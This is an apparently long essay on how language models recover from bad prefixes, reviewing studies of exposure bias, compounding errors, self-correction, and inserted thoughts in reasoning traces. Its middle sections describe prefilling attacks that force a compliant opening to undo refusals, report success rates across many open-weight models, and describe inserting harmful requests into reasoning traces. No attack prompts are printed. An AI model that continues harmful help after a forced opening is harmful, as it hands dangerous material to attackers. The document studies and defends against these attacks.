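The skill view assumes that a model has had some chance to learn what to do after a mistake. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, argued that ordinary training provides none, because the model only continues correct human text, a procedure called teacher forcing. When the model writes, it has to continue its own words, and this mismatch between training and writing is called *exposure bias*. The model never practises recovering from bad prefixes, so its errors accumulate. Ranzato and colleagues proposed using reinforcement learning, letting the model generate text during training and rewarding the finished sequence.

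The effect was smaller than many expected. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave a small transformer trained on Wikipedia either real text or its own text to continue. The quality scores of the continuations differed by less than 1%, and the gap did not widen clearly as the prefix grew from 20 to 60 words. Even when given real text with its words shuffled, the model went back to writing passable sentences. But these scores measure fluency, not truth. The model recovered the style of an encyclopedia, which is easier than recovering the facts. In one sample where it continued its own text, a British-decorated air vice marshal flies Japanese Zero fighters.

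Teacher forcing can also teach a model to rely too heavily on the prefix. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, built a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a start node and the model must write out the one that ends at a given goal. During training the model sees the correct path up to each node, so after the first step it can find every next node by looking up the one edge that continues from the last, without considering the goal. Only the first step requires a real choice, and the model gets too little help in learning it. Two different architectures failed on new puzzles of the same kind they had trained on. If such a model guesses the first node wrongly, it follows the wrong path to the end. The training objective causes this reliance on the prefix, and training the model to predict several tokens at once removed the problem in some settings.

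### The compounding-error argument

A better-known argument concerns what happens when a model writes, however it was trained. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, e is the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones, and an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix this. With steps in place of tokens and p for the accuracy of each step, the chance of success after t steps is

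p^t

At p = 0.99 this falls below one half at 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to give the length H at which a model still succeeds with probability s:

H ≈ ln s / ln p

Raising the per-step accuracy p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the task length a model can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693, so small gains in accuracy make much longer tasks feasible. On this account, skill delays the first error but does not help a model that has already made one.

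The formula assumes that step accuracy is constant and independent of earlier steps, and that the model never corrects itself, as Sinha and colleagues state. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun has called independence a strong assumption. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but asks whether it describes systems in use, which often include a checker that lets the model go back.

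Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy fell over a long run even when they gave the model an error-free history. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) examined reasoning traces and found an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Hard problems also produce clusters of errors, so this doesn't prove that one error caused the next. Clusters don't make a flawless run less likely, either. With those two rates, about 4.3% of 100-step runs would contain no error, compared with 3.5% if the same number of errors fell at random. The error rate after the first error matters only if the run can still succeed.

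Accuracy can also improve, or seem to. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate in a few key tokens. If 20 tokens in a thousand-token text each carry a 1% risk of error and the rest carry none, the whole text is correct 82% of the time. If every token carried that risk, the text would almost never be correct. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the failure rate stays constant over a task, but he withdrew the idea in February 2026. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* cites new fits to METR's data in which the rate declines as a task proceeds.

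Those fits compare different tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the decline even if no task's failure rate changes. If half the tasks have a 10% chance of failure per step and half have 1%, the average is 5.5% at the start and 2.2% among the runs that haven't failed after 20 steps. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, avoids this problem by using repeated runs of the same task. If each task has its own constant failure rate, two runs of it will both succeed exactly as often as one run would succeed at a task twice as long. For five frontier models, both runs succeeded more often than that, which suggests that the failure rate rises within a task. Whether it rises or falls is still unsettled, because the inference needs assumptions that the data can't test and, on a newer release of the data, depends on how METR obtained the human completion times.

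The assumption of no self-correction matters more here, because it means that a bad prefix binds every model completely. *Re²* (2026) nearly confirms this for reasoning traces. Once the early reasoning had gone wrong, the model rarely recovered, and the longer the wrong part, the worse its chances. But even a modest rate of repair lets many more runs survive. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model with three states, in which a clean run picks up an error with probability q, an error turns into failure with probability b, and the agent repairs an error with probability r. If q is 3% and b is 5% at each step, 11% of runs survive 100 steps when r is zero, 44% when r is 10%, and 77% when r is 50%. Self-correction can also do harm, since a model may "correct" something that was right. *The Horizon Gap* describes a widely cited finding that models revising their reasoning without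 outside feedback don't reliably improve and sometimes get worse.

The three views differ on how r changes as models become more capable. If better prediction binds a model more closely to the text already written, r falls. If skill frees the model from that text, r rises. If training decides, r depends on what the model was trained to do.

### The case that training decides

Ye and colleagues trained small models from scratch on artificial maths problems so that they could control every error in the data. Models that had seen only correct solutions still showed internal signs of having made a mistake, and a tiny amount of further training turned these signs into an error detector with over 99% accuracy. Light fine-tuning could not teach the same models to correct their errors. Models did learn to do so when they were pretrained on solutions containing mistakes followed immediately by corrections,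 or fully fine-tuned on enough of these solutions. A model can therefore have the knowledge it needs to abandon a bad step and still continue from it.

Even when about half the solution steps in the pretraining data had an inserted error, the finished models rarely made errors of their own. This is surprising under the prediction view, because a model that faithfully imitated its data would have made many. Perhaps the correct step was still the most likely one, because the errors were spread over many alternatives.

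Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found the same gap between knowing and doing in ordinary chat models. Tsui placed an identical error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, and defined the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with it in the user's turn)

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, and larger models did not consistently do better. Lack of knowledge can't explain the blind spot, since the same model fixed the same error when a user made it. Tsui blames the training data. In common instruction-tuning sets, the typical example contains no word that signals a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". The typical example contains 30 such words in one set of reasoning traces and 170 in another. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of correction cut the blind spot by 76%.

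Skill still limits how many errors models catch. When Tsui showed models errors they had made naturally, but presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Some of the blind spot may also come from the format, because a planted "The answer is 3." looks like a finished reply, so a model may stop there.

In the most direct comparison, Kim and colleagues trained copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model in different ways and had them continue from the first 30% of a wrong solution. The copy trained on wrong openings lost 6.5 percentage points of accuracy. A copy trained by ordinary reinforcement learning lost 16.9 points, though its accuracy from a clean start was nearly the same. The model lost 12.0 points before either training, so rewarding right answers made it more skilled but less able to recover. This may be because, under the formula above, the group contains few rescues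 to reward when nearly every attempt starts well. The result comes from one small model on maths problems, so it can't show that the same is true of frontier models.

The general claim that training decides is hard to refute, because pretraining is training too. A supporter can always say that the OLMo-2 models improved because a longer pretraining run contained more corrections. A testable version is that size makes little difference when exposure to bad prefixes is equal. Researchers could test this by training models of several sizes on the same data, with no corrections in it. If the larger models lost a steadily smaller share of their accuracy to the same bad prefixes, the view would be wrong. It would also be wrong if training on bad prefixes helped only with prefixes of the kind used in training. The Qwen2.5 results already count somewhat against the view, since those models differed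 mainly in size.

The table sets out what each view predicts. "Stronger" means a higher parameter count or more benchmark skill, except where a cell mentions reasoning.

| Question | Better prediction binds | Skill frees | Training decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do models resist a forced opening to an answer? | Stronger models follow it more closely | Stronger models turn back more often, especially if they can reason first | Resistance appears when developers train against forced openings, at any size |
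| Do they recover from inserted thoughts? | Stronger models carry a wrong thought further | Stronger models recover more, above all where they can check the claim | Models recover from the kinds of error they practised on |
| Do they repeat their own mistakes? | Each mistake raises the chance of another more steeply in stronger models | Stronger models, and those that reason at length, notice and stop | Size changes little, and rewarded practice at correcting changes a lot |
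| Does the answer depend on the written reasoning? | Editing the reasoning changes a stronger model's answer more | It changes the answer less, because the model can find the answer without it | It depends on whether training rewarded answers that follow from the reasoning |
| Do they recognise and reject foreign text? | Stronger models pick up more signs of another writer and continue as that writer | Stronger models recognise it more often and return to their usual behaviour | Models reject it only if training gave them a reason to, even when they recognise it |

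## Whether larger models resist a forced opening to their answer

In a *prefilling attack*, someone sends a chat model a harmful request and also writes the opening of its answer, so that the model appears to have agreed already. The model then continues from that opening. A well-trained model would refuse the request without the opening, so resistance is easy to recognise when the model goes back to refusing. Larger models should do this more often if skill frees them from the opening, and less often if better prediction binds them to it.

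### Why a compliant opening can undo a refusal

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, located the part of an answer that safety training changes. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers. At every position k in an answer h, they gave a safety-trained model and its base model the same request x and the same answer so far, and measured how far apart the two predictions were:

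D(k) = Σ P_safe(a | x, h₁ … hₖ₋₁) · log [ P_safe(a | x, h₁ … hₖ₋₁) / P_base(a | x, h₁ … hₖ₋₁) ], summed over all tokens a

The formula has the same form as the persuasion score, but it compares two models in one context instead of one model in two contexts. In models with 7 billion parameters from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, D was far higher at the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted the next words much as the base model did. Qi and colleagues call this pattern *shallow safety alignment*.

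Training can make a model look safe by changing only the first few tokens of its answers. In a made-up example, suppose training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 80% to 0.1% but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 90%. The model will then give the harmful answer about once in 1,100 runs on its own, but nine times in ten if someone forces the first token.

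Ordinary safety training does little to teach models to refuse after a harmful opening. The example answers that people write for training don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, developers score answers that the model itself produces, and once it almost always opens with a refusal to harmful requests, they have hardly any harmful openings to penalise. Of the two chat models, Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful requests, and Gemma with "I am unable" on 96.7%.

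A forced opening can also make a model refuse. The base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its answers with a few words of refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. The model had already learned in pretraining that a text which begins with a refusal seldom goes on to help, so safety training only had to supply the opening.

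Qi and colleagues also tested whether the first tokens of an answer matter when someone tries to remove a model's safety training. Fine-tuning the chat version of Llama 2 on harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they penalised changes to the first five tokens heavily and changes to later tokens lightly, fine-tuning on the same examples raised the rate to 4.6%.

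### Training a model to turn back

To fix this, Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024 to train on the missing cases. They built 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and becomes a refusal. The refusal came immediately in half of the training draws and after 1 to 100 harmful tokens in the rest. They also mixed in ordinary requests with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its behaviour elsewhere. The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave harmful help after the opening tokens of a harmful answer.

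| Tokens forced | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| After it | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

Before the extra training, the first five tokens caused most of the damage, and the next 35 added only 15 percentage points. After the training, D stayed high deep into the harmful answers. The model lost little general usefulness, as its win rate against an older model on a standard test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

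This result supports the view that training determines whether a model resists a forced opening, since a few hundred examples removed over nine-tenths of the attack's success without changing the parameter count. But the test openings were similar to those used in training. The same training only halved the success rate of an attack that searches for a disruptive string to add to the request, from 36.5% to 18.4% on the 330 requests.

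Work since Llama 2 (2023) has looked for easier or more general ways to get the same depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Between the 20th and the 100th token of the rejected answers, the average suppression of unsafe tokens rose from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models, and the models resisted prefills better. The method did not need examples of turning back from an unsafe answer, which suggests that the order of ordinary training material can also produce depth.

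*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether a defence designed against harmful prompts also helped against prefills of 5 to 25 tokens. Across five models, the defence reduced the attack's average success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%. Three of the models, with 2, 9 and 14 billion parameters, ended at 5.5% or lower, so the other two must still have averaged at least 46%. The paper concludes that some models may need training aimed specifically at prefills.

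Models can continue a harmful answer even though they carry information that could support a refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the model's turn, inserted it partway through a harmful answer, and examined the model's internal activity at that marker. The activity distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, more clearly the further the answer had gone. The signal was much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer. Similarly, the small maths models studied by Ye and colleagues carried internal signs of their errors but did not correct them.

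The ability to catch errors may do little to help a model resist a forced opening to a harmful answer, because that opening can be entirely accurate. Safety training has to give the model some other reason to abandon it.

### Fifty open models

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, February 2026) is the largest comparison of sizes. It tested 50 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) from six providers on 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each request had 23 types of opening, called strategies, with five variants of each. Every model therefore had 115 prefilled attempts at every request and, as a baseline, 115 attempts with no prefill.

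Two automatic judges read the request and the model's continuation, but not the prefill. One rated on a scale of 0 to 5 how much the text would help someone do harm, and the other only decided whether it was harmful. An attempt succeeded if the first judge gave at least 4 and the second agreed that the text was harmful. A strategy succeeded on a request if any of its five variants did. Struppek and colleagues then report two rates:

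- The *any-strategy rate* is the share of requests on which at least one of the 23 strategies succeeded.
- The *best-strategy rate* is the share of requests on which the single most successful strategy for that model succeeded.

The best-strategy rate measures how often an attacker succeeds using only the most effective strategy, while the any-strategy rate measures how often an attacker succeeds by trying all of them. If one strategy worked on half the requests and another worked only on the other half, the best-strategy rate would be 50% and the any-strategy rate 100%.

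In five of six large recent models from different families, the any-strategy rate was close to 100% and the best-strategy rate ran from 74% to over 90%. The sixth, Qwen3-Next Thinking, had rates of 75% and 32%. Struppek and colleagues conclude that size alone does not improve robustness, because prefill attacks succeeded at similar rates across sizes within most families. The following figures come from their detailed results. The baseline is the best of 23 groups of five attempts without a prefill, which matches the number of attempts behind the best-strategy rate. The last column is calculated from the two before it and gives the share of requests that were safe at baseline but no longer safe under the best strategy, assuming no request moved the other way.

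| Model, and where the prefill went | Parameters (billions) | Any strategy | Baseline | Best strategy | Safe cases lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, answer | 8 | 98.3% | 67.0% | 93.3% | 80% |
| | 70 | 98.3% | 36.3% | 93.3% | 89% |
| | 405 | 97.2% | 23.5% | 91.1% | 88% |
| Qwen3, answer | 0.6 | 90.5% | 39.7% | 77.1% | 62% |
| | 4 | 94.4% | 8.4% | 83.2% | 82% |
| | 32 | 96.6% | 5.6% | 91.1% | 91% |
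| Qwen3-2507 Thinking, reasoning | 4 | 69.8% | 1.1% | 25.7% | 25% |
| | 30 | 77.7% | 1.7% | 28.5% | 27% |
| | 235 | 84.4% | 1.1% | 43.0% | 42% |
| GPT-OSS, reasoning | 20 | 25.7% | 2.8% | 7.8% | 5% |
| | 120 | 25.1% | 0.6% | 17.3% | 17% |

The baseline rates complicate the conclusion that size makes no difference. Without a prefill, the largest Llama gave harmful help about a third as often as the smallest, but with one, their rates were nearly equal. An attacker using a prefill therefore succeeds about as often at every size. Measured by the change from baseline, however, the prefill affected the largest model more, raising its rate of harmful help by 68 percentage points, compared with 26 for the smallest.

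Shallow alignment predicts the same pattern, so this needn't mean that large models follow existing text more closely. If training has made the larger model better at opening with a refusal but has barely changed the rest of the answer, a forced opening will remove its whole advantage.

The small models' lower scores could also reflect limited ability, since a very small model may accept the opening and then write something useless, which counts as a failed attack. In Qwen3, the best-strategy rate was 99.4% for the smallest model and 100% for the largest when answers were judged only on harmfulness, but 77.7% and 93.3% when they were judged on helpfulness. Both models accepted the opening almost every time, but the larger one gave answers that were more useful to the attacker.

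### Can rates near 100% show a trend?

A rate that has reached its maximum can't rise any further, and the any-strategy rate reaches it very easily. Suppose each of the 115 attempts at a request had the same independent chance p of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)¹¹⁵

A model that turned back in 98 attempts out of 100 would still score 90%. One that turned back in 95 would score 99.7%, which is in practice indistinguishable from the score of a model that never turned back. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests are easier than others, so the true figures rise more slowly. Still, two models could differ greatly in how often they resist and both score near the maximum. The difference between 98.3% and 97.2% in the Llama rows is two requests out of 179.

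The best-strategy rate leaves more room for differences between models to show, because it rests on five attempts. Even so, by the same arithmetic, a model reaches 90% if each attempt succeeds 37% of the time. The published rates measure what a determined attacker can get, so they support the conclusion that models of every size are similarly vulnerable. They are weak evidence about whether size changes how strongly an opening constrains a model, which the average success rate of a single attempt would measure better.

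Few families are well below the ceiling, but those are more informative. In Qwen3-2507 Thinking, robustness fell as size rose. The trend was steeper on a second set of 313 requests covering a wider range of harms, with any-strategy rates of 54.3%, 75.7% and 86.3% from the smallest model to the largest. Among the results from this experiment, these fit the prediction view best. On the 179 requests, however, the clear trend appears only when both judges must approve the same text, and either judge alone put all three models above 92%. As with the small Qwen3 models, greater helpfulness could account for part of the rise. The two larger models also differ from the smallest in design, since they are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. The 30-billion model uses about 3 billion, fewer than the 4-billion model. Struppek and colleagues suggest that the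 design may explain the trend.

The results were different for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family. With the prefill in the reasoning stage, the any-strategy rate was about 25% for both sizes. The larger model usually wrote a short explanation of why the request was not allowed and then refused. On the second set of requests, its any-strategy rate was lower than the smaller model's (18.5% against 25.9%), but its best-strategy rate was no lower on either set. Larger size seems to weaken resistance in one family and has no consistent effect in the other, so these results don't establish a general rule.

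Model families of similar size differ from each other much more than models within a family do. Qwen3-Next comes in two versions with 80 billion parameters each, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. The best strategy succeeded on 32.4% of requests to the reasoning version and 87.2% of requests to the other. Parameter count can't explain that gap, but reasoning and training both could.

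Struppek and colleagues also tested copies of the models whose refusals had been removed by editing the weights. The copy of the reasoning version scored 78.2% with five attempts per request and no prefill, so even a model that doesn't refuse falls well short of 100% on this measure. The 32.4% is far enough below 78.2% to show real resistance to any one strategy. Little of that resistance remains when an attacker tries all 23 strategies, since the any-strategy rate is 75.4%.

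Several reasoning models wrote harmful material in the reasoning stage and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues count this as a success for the attacker, who can read both. It is mixed evidence on whether the models were bound by the prefix, because they did refuse, but only after writing the harmful material.

GPT-OSS did not resist every kind of attack. When the forced opening was placed in the answer and the models did no reasoning first, the any-strategy rate was at least 99% for both sizes. An opening tailored to the 120-billion model also succeeded on 92.2% of requests. So the ability to reason at length seems to help only when the model gets to use it and the opening isn't tailored to how it reasons. The 120-billion model's results were 25% in one setup and nearly 100% in another, a wider spread than any change of size in the experiment produced.

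### Coherent openings and the logic of a text

Openings that read naturally and concerned the subject of the request generally influenced the answer more than generic or scrambled ones. This suggests that, as the prediction view holds, the model responds partly to what the words imply, namely that an author has started on a particular answer and means to finish it. If a prefill worked only by occupying the positions where a refusal would normally appear, almost any words would do.

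Other explanations fit the same finding. A model can easily refuse after a generic expression of agreement, since people often begin politely and then decline. Scrambled text may impair the model's work as a whole, and a model that struggles to write anything useful after a garbled opening will look robust to it. In the Qwen3-Next models, most prefills hardly affected scores on a mathematics benchmark, but those that disrupted the flow of the text lowered them.

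Models may also resist an opening because it is unfamiliar. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) tried several openings on three models that each refused over 93% of harmful requests without a forced opening, and found that the most effective opening differed from model to model. One explanation it offers is that models reject openings too unlike their usual output. If so, a model would abandon a strange opening whatever it said, and we would expect tailored text to work against GPT-OSS, as it did.

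Comparing models of different sizes could help separate these accounts. If larger models are bound by the logic of a text, the advantage of coherent openings over scrambled ones should widen as models within a family get larger, after accounting for how much scrambling harms their general performance. The overall success rates can't show this because they take the best result across all the openings.

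### Who can prefill a model

Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the software that assembles its input, so they can write the opening of its answer. A company that serves a closed model can refuse requests that include such an opening, and can also screen inputs and outputs. People who run a model on their own machines can turn these filters off, which leaves the model's training as the only safeguard.

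Closed models have not always been protected in this way. Struppek and colleagues note that several providers' interfaces support prefilling. Anthropic once recommended the technique, but even then did not allow it with extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons at length before answering.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* confirms that the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview were the first to reject prefilled answers with an error. Models older than 4.6 still accept them. The guide explains that models are now intelligent enough, and good enough at following instructions, that most uses of prefilling no longer need it. One of those uses was getting round unnecessary refusals, which the guide says Claude now handles much better. The change may well have made attacks harder, but Anthropic's explanation doesn't mention attacks or give safety as a reason.

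The restriction still applies to Anthropic's current models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the same error for prefilled answers and also describes a check on earlier text. If a developer changes earlier messages and then sends back reasoning that Claude wrote after them, the request fails unless the developer chooses to have that reasoning dropped. Claude Opus 5.5 has a similar check, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, though it is optional for older accounts. The check ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it, but doesn't stop a developer from supplying invented Claude messages with no reasoning attached.

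Some models resist a prefill even when the interface doesn't block it. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026) ran 1,800 tests on three frontier models and found that attacks of this general type worked very well on some of them, but that Claude Haiku 4.5 was robust. Haiku 4.5 is Anthropic's small model and predates the withdrawal, so neither great size nor a closed interface is needed to explain its resistance. The results also depended on the software serving each model, so they don't show how much of the resistance comes from training.

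Resistance does not automatically improve with each generation. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 found it better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, but slightly more susceptible to forced openings (prefills) and to harmful standing instructions from a developer (system prompts). Anthropic can still run such tests internally, but outside researchers can no longer force the opening of an answer on its newest models through the public interface. Independent evidence on the effect of size therefore comes mainly from open models, which are less capable.

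## Whether stronger reasoning models recover from inserted thoughts

After a thought is inserted into its reasoning trace, a model can still reason for thousands of tokens and compare the thought with the user's question, so if greater capability helps models recover from a bad prefix, it should help here. Three large experiments on open reasoning models got different results. In one, larger models recovered less often from short irrelevant thoughts, and in another, benchmark scores hardly predicted recovery. In the third, most models recovered nearly always, and the smallest did worst. All three experiments included the same model family, so much of the disagreement can be traced to where the text was inserted.

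### Unhelpful thoughts at the start of the trace

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, put text at the very beginning of the trace, before the model had written anything. They used four kinds of unhelpful thought:

- *Uninformative* thoughts ramble without mentioning anything specific to the problem.
- *Irrelevant* thoughts work on an entirely different question.
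- *Misdirecting* thoughts work on a slightly altered question, such as the value of a polynomial at 6 when the user asked for its value at 8.
- *Incorrect* thoughts work on the right question and reach a wrong answer.

The main models were five sizes of R1-Distill, from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek made them by *distillation*, which means training them on the outputs of another model, its much larger reasoning model R1. The 2,064 questions covered mathematics, science and programming. Yang and colleagues also cut the irrelevant and misdirecting thoughts to 10%, 33% and 66% of their length.

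When the researchers asked models whether a given thought was useful for answering a question, the models usually judged correctly, and larger models did so more often. Only incorrect thoughts were hard to spot. But when the researchers inserted the same thoughts into the models' reasoning traces, every kind lowered accuracy, by up to 92% of its original value. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models are much worse at noticing edits to their own traces than at judging whether a thought is useful.

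With irrelevant thoughts cut to 10%, the smallest model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, even though the largest was more accurate without any insertion. The largest model was therefore hurt more by every measure: points lost, share of accuracy kept, growth in errors and change in odds. Such agreement is rare in this field. This is inverse scaling in the strict sense, and the trend was similar in two other families with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, s1.1 and LG's EXAONE Deep. The trend was weaker for thoughts cut to 33% or 66% and flat for complete ones. A complete thought ends with an answer to the other question, which may lead models of any size to stop reasoning.

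Yang and colleagues read 30 failures and 30 successes of the 70-billion-parameter model on problems where a short irrelevant thought had been inserted. In 28 of the failures, the model carried on with the wrong question. All but one of the failures contained at least one self-check, such as "wait, let me check", but the model was checking its steps within the wrong problem. In 16 of the successes, the model noticed that it was working on something the user hadn't asked. In nine it returned to the question only when writing the final response, and in five it was right by chance.

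A standing instruction to look for mistakes changed the models' accuracy by between −0.05 and +0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1. Adding "But wait, let me think again" directly after the inserted thought raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 for incorrect and complete misdirecting thoughts, but accuracy was still at most half its normal level. For the other kinds of thought, the gain was 0.02 to 0.13. Larger models still did worse than smaller ones with short irrelevant thoughts.

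In the last experiment, the user asked a harmless question, and the researchers inserted a harmful one into the trace, along with a short passage meant to overcome a refusal. In all three families, the smallest model gave the fewest harmful answers and returned to the harmless question most often. When nearly identical text was in the user's message instead, the trend in the R1-Distill family reversed and larger models resisted better. The tests also differ in that only the trace version gives the model a harmless question to return to. Even so, someone who tested only user messages would have concluded that size makes these models more resistant.

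### Interruptions in the middle of a solution

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, varied the point of insertion. They took a question that a model had answered correctly and kept the first 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its reasoning. Then they added the words "Wait. Let me think" and the first fifth of the same model's reasoning on another question. *Recoverability* is how often the model still answers the original question correctly.

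The main comparison used 200 mathematics questions that each of the 15 models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, had solved in all eight attempts. Every model therefore started near 100%, so a drop in percentage points is nearly the same as a proportional drop. Average recoverability was 74.9%. AM-Thinking-32B had the best average on mathematics benchmarks, 82.6%, but recovered only 33.4% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% on the benchmarks and recovered 98.4% of the time.

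Those two models differ in nearly everything, so comparisons within a family are more useful. In Qwen3, recoverability fell steadily with size, from 98.4% at 1.7 billion parameters to 85.9% at 8 billion and 71.8% at 32 billion. In R1-Qwen, the R1-Distill models that DeepSeek built on Alibaba's Qwen, it rose from 60.6% at 1.5 billion to 73.5% at 7 billion, then fell to 69.8% at 32 billion. Recoverability was lower on programming questions but followed the same pattern in each family. From the smallest model to the largest, it was 77.4%, 67.6% and 46.8% for Qwen3, and 40.6%, 54.5% and 40.7% for R1-Qwen.

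The source of the distracting text had little effect on recovery. When Li and Goyal repeated the test with traces from five other models, AM-Thinking-32B recovered in 33.9% of cases, compared with 33.4% before. The largest change was for R1-Qwen-1.5B, which rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. If models abandoned a passage because its style was unfamiliar, the differences should have been larger and more consistent.

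The same paper also tests the opposite case, in which the inserted text is right. Each model's reasoning began with the first 20% to 80% of a correct trace from a stronger model. *Guidability* is the share of problems the model then solved, counting only those it had solved at most once in eight attempts by itself. On mathematics problems too hard for all ten models tested, no model averaged above 9.2%. This may be hardly any gain, since one success in eight unaided attempts is already 12.5%. On each model's own list of hard problems, the scores were 19.7% to 35.0%, but 18.6% of the guiding passages already contained the answer. On problems the models could solve anyway, similar guidance left accuracy at 98% or more, so the mere presence of another model's reasoning didn't confuse them.

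A correct prefix does little for a model that can't finish the work, and further reasoning may even lead a weak model away from it. In programming, R1-Qwen-1.5B passed 60.8% of its hard problems when it continued reasoning after 80% of a guide's trace, but 66.0% when the researchers closed the trace at that point and made it answer at once. Within R1-Qwen, guidability on the shared mathematics problems rose with model size, from 3.0% to 6.0% to 9.2%. The larger models benefited more from correct prefixes, but these figures can't show whether they followed the text more closely or were better at completing the solution.

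### One bad step in a good solution

The most favourable results come from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* They took correct traces from nine models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and cut them at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of their length. At the cut they made one of seven changes:

- Two were harmless: a correct step by another model, and a paraphrase of the whole trace so far.
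- Two were noise: random characters, and a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- Three were misleading: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and the opening sentence of a train of thought about an unrelated topic.

The model then wrote eight continuations, and a case counted as a recovery if at least five reached the right answer. The test used problems that every model had solved: 600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic.

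Models recovered in nearly all cases under most conditions, and changes early in the trace did more damage than late ones. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that robustness improves with size, but in the main results the difference is mainly between the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which did worst, and the others, which performed similarly. Part of that model's deficit may be unrelated to the insertions. The test included problems for which each model had produced a correct trace. This is a looser filter than requiring eight successes in eight attempts, so a small model may solve some of these problems only some of the time. The model's scores were also broadly similar for harmless and misleading changes, which is consistent with it often failing even without them.

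Repeated errors give cleaner evidence. On the logic problems, von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The R1-Distill models built on Qwen lost less the larger they were:

| Parameters (billions) | Accuracy after one wrong step | After five | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 63.4% | 45.6% | 17.8 |
| 7 | 94.2% | 84.9% | 9.3 |
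| 14 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 5.0 |
| 32 | 98.9% | 94.7% | 4.2 |

The last column compares each model with itself, so general unreliability matters less. Another test switched models 30% of the way through the trace. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, recovered in 97% to 99% of cases whichever model had begun the trace, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model recovered in 65% to 67%. Recovery therefore depended far more on the ability of the model that continued the trace than on which model had begun it.

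The unrelated sentence is the change that most resembles the irrelevant thoughts of Yang and colleagues, and the results here are less encouraging. Models typically followed the new topic for a sentence or two and then turned back, but EXAONE-Deep-32B often failed to do so. On the logic problems, adding the single word "Wait" after the unrelated sentence raised the average recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when the sentence came at 10% of the trace, and by 6.7 points at 90%. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, the models must have recovered in less than 80% of the early cases without that word. After a wrong step, the same word added about one point at most. Averaged over all seven changes at the 10% mark, the benefit was 10.9 points for EXAONE-Deep-32B and 0.3 for QwQ-32B. The two models are the same size and both were trained with reinforcement learning, so neither factor accounts for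 the difference.

Von Recum and colleagues think models recover mainly by expressing doubt. In undisturbed traces, a classifier marked 15.3% of sentences as expressing doubt about what came before. The share jumped after an insertion and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in traces that ended with the right answer. Larger models reacted more consistently.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The paraphrase kept the content in over 90% of the traces checked but removed most of the hesitations, and the models continued just as confidently, expressing doubt in only 7.6% of sentences. Although this change looked harmless, it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other. The models followed the style of the prefix, which reduced their ability to catch mistakes.

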